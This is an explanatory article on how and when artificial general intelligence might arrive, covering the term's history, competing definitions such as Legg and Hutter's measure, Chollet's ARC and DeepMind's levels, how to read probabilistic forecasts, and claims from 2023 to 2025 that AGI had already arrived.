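# When artificial general intelligence will arrive, and whether it had already arrived by 2025

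## What AGI means and what a timeline is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at human level across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning, calculating and learning. Several AI companies openly pursue it. People disagree about whether it exists yet. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, treats it as hypothetical. In September 2026, however, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both announced that it had arrived. Others expect it in a few years or in several decades, and some think the idea is too confused to have a date.

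### Narrow and general AI

For most of the field's history, AI researchers built narrow systems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A general system can take on tasks it wasn't built for.

Generality is a separate matter from skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes the point in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026): a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first AI models that could converse were barely articulate and yet general. AGI in the usual sense needs both the breadth and the human level. Agüera y Arcas asks only for breadth, and so dates AGI to the moment when machines acquired language. (How definitions of AGI differ is a subject of its own.)

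### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in the paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that self-replicating factories and automated armies could drive rival states into an arms race too fast to control. Gubrud used the phrase for machines that would replace human planners and operators. They had to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military job that otherwise needs a human mind, but they did not have to be conscious. Gubrud also doubted that such machines would look much like people, and expected them to develop in odd, uneven forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

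Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin arrived at the same term independently of Gubrud. Around 2002 they were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm, and learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

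The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured a rival term, "strong AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he decided against it because its opposite, "weak AI", is a poor description of a chess program as strong as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines can have minds. He concedes that "AGI" also has faults, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the phrase as a name for work aimed at building general intelligence "in the short term".

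Not everyone in the field welcomed the term. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, said in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that it worked as "a pejorative", because it cast everyone outside the AGI camp as doing trivial work. The goal has also narrowed since 1970, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Robots turned out to be hard to build, and according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in the same article, researchers limited their definitions to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

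Superintelligence, the next level after AGI, is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The early AGI researchers expected machines to pass through the human level on the way there. Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point", and Gubrud had already given a practical reason for thinking so. A machine that merely reproduces human intelligence does not tire, has direct access to calculators and databases, and can run as thousands of copies without each one needing twenty years of schooling. People now often conflate the two ideas, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

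In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers cannot name the step at which they entered the cloud, but at some point they are clearly inside it and later clearly above it. Ord thinks the concept of AGI is useful while AGI is far off but much less useful near the threshold, and that it is already debatable whether we have reached the cloud.

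### Language models, agents and benchmarks

The debate centres on large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next word well. To produce an answer, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. Predicting the next word of a physics lecture or a court judgment requires knowledge of grammar and a good deal about the world. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to work through problems at length.

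An agent is an AI model given tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and left to carry out a multi-step task. The model proposes an action, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) likens benchmarks to student exams, and they share some of the weaknesses of exams. The questions may have been in the model's training text. Passing the bar exam is also poor evidence of how well a machine would do legal work, because examiners design the exam for people, who have other abilities that it doesn't test. Scores also depend on the software around the model. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*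 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, with the test makers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

### Jagged capability

AI systems are superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others. This is usually called jagged capability, or jagged intelligence, a phrase that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the researcher Andrej Karpathy. In early 2025 the stock example was a model that could answer doctoral-level science questions but miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Stronger models are still uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"; 吴, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with its 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and its 41.4%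 on a test of office workflows. The tests do not share a scale, and a competent office worker might not score 100% on the workflow test either, so the scores are only a rough guide to how uneven the model is.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) measures capability more carefully, estimating eight separate abilities for six systems from Google and OpenAI. All six were strong and weak in much the same abilities, and scores varied far more between abilities than between systems. Google's two Gemini 3 models came out ahead, mainly through gains in planning and cognitive control, though their lead varied from one ability to another.

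The date a system reaches "human level" therefore depends on how its performance is judged across tasks and which humans it is compared with. A machine might be better at mathematics than any living mathematician but worse at filing invoices than an office temp. It would be above human level if its performance were averaged over tasks, but below it if it had to match people at every task. More testing can't settle this disagreement, because the two verdicts use different rules. The choice of human also matters, because a leading specialist sets a much higher bar than an ordinary adult.

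Jaggedness also makes one ability an unreliable guide to another. Someone who writes excellent software can usually check their own work, so people assume the same of a model that codes well. In a chess example from *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a model with superhuman coding skill failed repeatedly but didn't use an already loaded chess library to test whether its proposed positions were valid. The paper suggests that models lack certain abilities, including metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility, but presents this as a presumption. The causes of jaggedness remain poorly understood.

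### How to read a forecast of a date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. People often give a single year, but the belief behind it is a spread of probabilities over many years, and the year can refer to quite different parts of that spread. The following invented distribution shows what a forecaster might believe at the end of 2026.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
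|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 13% | 23% |
| 2029 | 9% | 32% |
| 2030 | 7% | 39% |
| 2031 | 6% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |
| 2033–2040 | 18% | 68% |
| 2041–2060 | 14% | 82% |
| 2061–2100 | 8% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, yet the forecaster gives a 77% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2032. The "10% by" year is 2027 and the "90% by" year is 2100. These forecasts typically have a short early side and a long late tail, because AGI cannot arrive before today but its delay has no natural limit.

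As Lewis (2026) points out in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, any chance of "never", however small, makes the ordinary average date infinite or undefined. Averaging only the cases in which AGI does arrive gives roughly 2039 for the table, with each period's probability placed at its midpoint. The same person could therefore truthfully answer 2028, 2032 or 2039, and listeners would mistake these answers for three different forecasts.

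Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher with a reputation for expecting AI soon. It concerns Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter bar than AGI. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord remarks that when a forecast names a year, most people think they can complain if the event hasn't happened by then.

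*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of AI overtaking human researchers in 2027. The group considered that the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. When they published a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that the experts had postponed their prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains that reporters had compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

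Many forecasts are also conditional. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI) would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group's August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), depended on a stronger condition, that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

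To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to account for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody slows development and 20% if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post as their forecast. If governments or companies took that advice, missing the milestone in 2027 would not count against the forecast.

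### Two questions about the present, and the main positions

The answer to "Is AGI here?" depends on the date, so the AI systems of 2025 and the much stronger systems of late 2026 need to be judged separately. Under one fixed definition, if the 2025 systems were AGI, the 2026 systems are too, but if they were not, the 2026 systems still could be. A test score from September 2026 is not evidence about a model from the year before. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia made their announcements about GPT-6 Astra, and the AGI Society observes that neither named a definition or a threshold.

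Some people think AGI is already here, including Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models qualified because they could do things their makers had not directly trained them to do. Others expect it within a few years, such as Lifland and colleagues, who give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Still others have expected a longer wait, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045, according to Ord. METR attributes much of the disagreement between these last two groups to whether a few more years of larger models and more computing power will be enough or whether AGI needs fundamentally new methods.

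A smaller group says AGI will never arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both denied that machines could reach human intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the question. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

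## How definitions of AGI differ

"Human level across most or all cognitive tasks" is a rough definition of AGI, but it leaves a lot open. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things undecided: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Published definitions differ in five choices, so two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

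### The five choices

Definitions of AGI differ in which humans they compare AI with. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare definitions from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google and find that each could refer to the best human at a task, a randomly selected human, or the average of all humans. A strict definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to outperform the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Most adults cannot program, so a mediocre coding model easily beats the median adult but loses to the median programmer. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers the comparison with the median programmer because employers don't hire people at random.

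Definitions also differ in which tasks they cover. Microsoft's covers all tasks, while Google's covers most cognitive ones. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would require a robot. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions before proposing their own, and found that most leave out physical work.

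Definitions also differ on how reliable and adaptable the system must be. Reliability matters in long tasks because a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. Marcus requires reliability at least comparable to a human's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not, which is why Morris and colleagues reject their claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues argue that a model that writes code but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan instead emphasizes adaptability, requiring an AGI to be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can.

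Few definitions set a limit on cost. High-level machine intelligence, a milestone used in surveys of AI researchers, is an exception, since it requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under most other definitions, a system could qualify even if it used a million dollars of computing to do work that an accountant finishes in a morning.

Finally, definitions differ on whether a machine must actually be used for a job or only be able to do it. A machine might be able to do a doctor's job but go unused because the law forbids it to prescribe. Morris and colleagues count ability alone. They argue that if AGI had to be in use, its arrival would depend on legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to what the machine can do.

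### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The most abstract definition has no humans in it at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that psychologists had given and boiled them down to one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. A maze, a game of chess or an exam can all take this form. The agent's score is

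$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from the history so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can specify and that never pay out a total reward above 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
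- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it (its Kolmogorov complexity).
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligent person doesn't choose it, and an agent that habitually made such choices would score badly on this measure.

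An invented example shows how strongly the weights favor simple environments. A specialist earns a reward of 0.9 in one environment with a complexity of 20 bits, and nothing anywhere else. A crude learner earns 0.5 in one environment with a complexity of 5 bits. The specialist scores 0.9 divided by about a million, while the learner scores 0.5 divided by 32, which is about 18,000 times higher. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

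Nobody can compute the score. Its weights depend on the shortest program for each environment, and confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Even if the weights were known, the sum has infinitely many terms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the score and conceded that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". Legg and Hutter defend the approach by comparing intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians also define by an ideal that no finite set of tests can fully check.

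The weights are open to criticism. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so it depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable language. But the weights fall exponentially with complexity, so a shift of 10 bits can change one by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight.

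Legg and Hutter's scale has no mark for the human level, which is the bigger difficulty for dating AGI. They were not even sure that people would score well on it, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) keeps the score as a theoretical measure that extends to superintelligence, but defines AGI as median human performance at most cognitive tasks.

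### Chollet's efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". His definition takes into account the scope of the tasks, how much they differ from what the system has met before, how much knowledge its makers built in, and how much experience it needed. He objects to measuring what a system can already do because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data, so a high score may reflect only how much data they had. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he calls intelligence a process and skill its output. If a person plays a new card game decently after three hands, and a program reaches the same standard after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the person is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition.

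Chollet's ARC benchmarks apply the idea through puzzles that a solver has not seen before. The newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is interactive and measures efficiency by the number of moves a system needs to solve an environment on first contact. A system beats the benchmark if it at least matches human efficiency, averaged over a private set of environments. Counting moves makes people and machines easy to compare, but it ignores the amount of computation between moves, which can vary enormously. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzles, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

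Passing Chollet's test requires little knowledge, and a machine that knew all of medicine could still fail it. Some researchers doubt that doing well on such a test reflects anything people want from AI. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' results on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks with their LMArena rankings, which are based on human preference, and with their scores on tasks such as answering questions and extracting information. Models with better ARC scores did not reliably do better on the other measures. This is evidence against using ARC to judge usefulness, but it is less damaging to Chollet's definition, which already separates learning from useful skill.

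### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, define AGI with a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate a system separately on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
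| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

Above Level 1, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by meeting the threshold on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may be much better at some. By the paper's estimate, the leading language models in September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging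 AGI" overall.

Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging AGI level of their scale and OpenAI's three levels higher, at Exceptional AGI. They consider Competent AGI the best match for most traditional uses of the term "AGI".

Google DeepMind revised the paper in September 2025 and renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso". The revision still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", and Todd cites this to argue that the models of early 2026 fell short. This is weak evidence about those models, because the revision still dates its assessment of language models to September 2023, and the newest general system in its table is the 2023 version of Gemini.

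Morris and colleagues say that "most" tasks probably means a very high share but less than 100%, since people are also better at some tasks than others. They provide neither a list of tasks nor a benchmark. They are more definite about the ability to learn new skills, which they call essential to generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several grades of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the 2023 scale treats a system as either narrow or general.

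A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to an actual test. It lists ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, though it says good tests for these four are largely missing. It proposes to plot where a system falls in the range of human scores on each faculty, without combining the ten into one number. The human scores would come from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the company's 2023 paper compared systems with people skilled at each task. The newer standard is much lower for anything few people train in, such as translation or programming.

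### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. The paper's scorecard, the most detailed so far, is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of statistical work on which human test scores rise and fall together. The theory arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. The scorecard gives up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI.

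Each broad ability divides into narrower ones worth a few points each. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, consists of deduction (2 points), induction (4), working out what other people believe (2), planning (1) and inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback (1). GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 here, losing two points for induction and one for the sorting rule. Testers judge whether a system can do each kind of task using the best tests available at the time, not a fixed set of questions, and two testers may arrive at different totals.

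| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

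GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories. The sample tasks are everyday ones, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia. GPT-5 also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and none for visual reasoning.

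The total depends heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. An ability that includes quick reactions and fluent mouse movement counts as much as reasoning. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared 70 equally, GPT-5 would drop to 44%. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics were worth 20 points each and the other seven shared 40 equally, it would rise to 74%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give zero. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that other weightings could be reasonable and that a total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall but 0% for memory storage would still be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

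The 100% mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. It represents someone who has mastered every tested area, so many college graduates would presumably fall short.

A deeper objection is to grading machines with a theory about people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many of them someone has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and one common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% to 64% after models specialised for reasoning appeared, though the 64% is based on only four models. The correlations may also have a different cause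 in machines, because models learn from overlapping text, later models are better at nearly everything, and companies train with known benchmarks in mind.

If the pattern of abilities can change with a new training method, the ten human categories may not be the right ones for AI. A short test is informative about a person because the result predicts much else about them, but it may not do the same for a model. Morris and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests are valid for computers before adopting them. The theory's defenders can answer that the scorecard only checks whether a machine has each of the abilities people have, which is a fair question however those abilities are related inside the machine.

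### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Like the DeepMind scale, this definition depends only on what a machine achieves, not how, and its tasks are those people already do for pay. Morris and colleagues point out that this leaves out abilities with no well-defined market value, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They also note that much paid work is physical, though OpenAI probably didn't mean to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021.

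"Most" is again ambiguous, because it can refer to a share of wages or a share of jobs. If AI outperformed people in occupations that pay 55% of all wages but employ only 35% of workers, it would be AGI by wages but not by jobs. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is a machine. Mann's milestone is the point at which AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by their monetary value.

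According to leaked documents, Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the iPhone has also generated billions but is not generally intelligent. The figure had a contractual purpose, because Microsoft's rights under the partnership did not extend to AGI. Fletcher and Khan observe that such a threshold can reward a company for delaying announcing AGI or keeping the definition vague, even if the technology doesn't change.

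Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on the risks of AI, defines "transformative AI" as AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution, without comparing it to human workers. A system could qualify without being general, for example if it were brilliant at scientific research but hopeless at most other jobs. Todd likes this focus on consequences but notes that it doesn't help predict which systems will be transformative.

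### One system under all five

A hypothetical system works only with text. On any text task that would take a person up to a day, such as drafting a contract or fixing a program, it is as good as the top tenth of people who do that work. It is cheap to run, but it retains nothing from one day to the next, so it never gets better at a job over weeks.

Legg and Hutter's measure can't be used to decide whether the system is AGI, because it gives a score on a scale but sets no threshold. The system would surely score far above Deep Blue, since it can work out many simple environments within a day, but it would lose reward wherever success depends on lessons from long ago.

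The system is probably not AGI by Chollet's definition. Its expertise in contracts may come only from a large training set, and it cannot learn any skill that takes people weeks to acquire. A benchmark of short puzzles might miss this weakness, so the system could pass the test without meeting the definition it is based on.

Under Google DeepMind's levels, the system is more likely to rate as an Emerging AGI than an Expert AGI. It would be an Expert AGI if day-long text tasks made up "most cognitive tasks", but many cognitive tasks involve images, speech or projects that last for months. Morris and colleagues also treat learning new skills as a prerequisite for generality.

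On the Hendrycks scorecard, a system with full marks for knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning and memory retrieval gets 50%. The text-based parts of working memory and speed add 2 and 3 points. With nothing for vision, hearing or memory storage, its total is 55%, slightly below GPT-5's. Even with perfect sight and hearing and full speed, the system would reach only 90%, short of AGI, because it would still lack memory storage.

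Under an economic definition, the system could well count as AGI. It outperforms people at most valuable office work if a company can divide that work into tasks that take a day or less. It fails if it is judged on whole jobs, because employees are expected to learn their employer's clients and habits over time, and it has little chance if physical work counts.

An AI system that lacks long-term memory could be given a notebook to write in every evening and read every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues regard similar workarounds as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability, and they doubt that feeding a model ever longer records can sustain work that builds on weeks of context. Burnell and colleagues would test the system together with its built-in tools, including the notebook, although they admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.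 Adding the notebook could therefore count as progress towards AGI for the second group but not for the first.

Aguilera Briones applied the same exercise to the real claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones judged that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet approaches, and the verdict under the economic definition was left open because Aguilera Briones lacked evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are debatable, but some disagreement among the definitions is hard to avoid.

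### Whether to drop the term

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks it is time to stop talking about AGI. Toner argues that AI's jagged capabilities have caused some definitions of AGI to be met years before others may be. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, all the definitions would have been met at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Like Ord, Toner pictures AGI as a cloud, and thinks AI is already inside it. One listener may now take the word to mean a current chatbot with tools, and another an AI that could run civilisation without people.

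Toner suggests that people name the specific change they expect and why it matters. For example, fully automated AI research might set off an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as a person might cause massive and permanent job losses, and AI that no longer needed humans for energy or chips could dispense with them. Forecasters already use some narrower milestones, such as the Automated Coder, which covers only programming at a leading AI company. Todd also recommends such milestones, and adds one for AI that can do most remote work at or below the cost of a skilled human. Dhar and colleagues want to drop "intelligence" as well, and measure how broadly and reliably a model performs and how its success rate falls as tasks get harder.

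One argument for keeping the old term is Todd's, that the human level is a natural place to draw a line. AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, he argues, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce. Toner's milestones also require the five choices. Someone has to decide how good the automated research must be, what it may cost, and whether "fully" allows for a human who signs off on the results. But a dispute about one kind of work is easier to settle than a dispute about all kinds, because the two sides can at least look at the same work.

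## The case that AGI had arrived by 2025

People who think AGI had arrived by 2025 regard the shift from narrow to general systems as the decisive event. They disagree about how much skill a machine needs in addition to breadth, so they date the arrival anywhere from 2020 to the end of 2025.

### The claims, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5

In early 2023, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck had early access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and tested its reasoning. Bubeck and a colleague discuss this work in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*. The team published its observations as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The word "sparks" implies early signs of AGI rather than its arrival. Later that year, Morris and colleagues also reported that some experts believed "sparks" of AGI were present.

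In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the leading models were already general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input they handled (such as text and images), the languages they used, and their ability to pick up a new task from instructions. The last matters most for the argument because it lets models do tasks that no engineer planned for. For example, someone can make up the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, then ask a model for examples. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, could not have accepted that request.

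Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the AI models of 2023 to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any sequence of instructions, including loops and conditions. The analogy is a good argument that the models were general but a weaker one that they had reached human level, since nobody had to compare ENIAC with a person to decide whether it was a computer, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases.

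Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attributed other people's reluctance to recognize AGI to four causes: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Motives don't settle whether a claim is true, but the two also answered critics who say a machine must be built in a certain way to count as intelligent, for example by manipulating explicit symbols. They replied that passing a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, the critics should improve the test.

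On 6 December 2024 (the date given by Windows Central), the OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi posted that the company had already achieved AGI. OpenAI had just fully released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Kazemi conceded that o1 was not better than every human at every task, but called it "better than most humans at most tasks". Al-Sibai objected that this was a convenient and unconventional definition. It also sets a low bar, since it compares the model with untrained people. Kazemi also answered the objection that language models only follow recipes by arguing that the scientific method is itself a recipe, "observe, hypothesize, and verify", as quoted in *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024).

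In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote of OpenAI's o3, "I think it is AGI, seriously". The post, Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), suggested that readers ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Cowen's examples in a follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), included why the painter David Burliuk's early works sell for more than the late ones and how US trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Cowen thought that human experts would struggle to match o3's answers, but granted that it made errors and that questions easy for people could trick it. These questions favour a model, since each calls for a page or so of informed prose and a model has read far more than any expert. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, was more cautious that month. In a passage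 quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick was unsure whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, but thought one could credibly call them "Jagged AGI".

By the end of 2025, the claims were about the work models could do rather than the questions they could answer. Willison (2026), a programmer, felt that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed an invisible line and could now solve many harder coding problems. According to Willison (2025), Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported adding 40,000 lines of code in thirty days, all written by the agent running on Opus 4.5. Jackson Kernion, a colleague of Cherny's, wrote that Opus 4.5 "is as much AGI as I ever hoped for".

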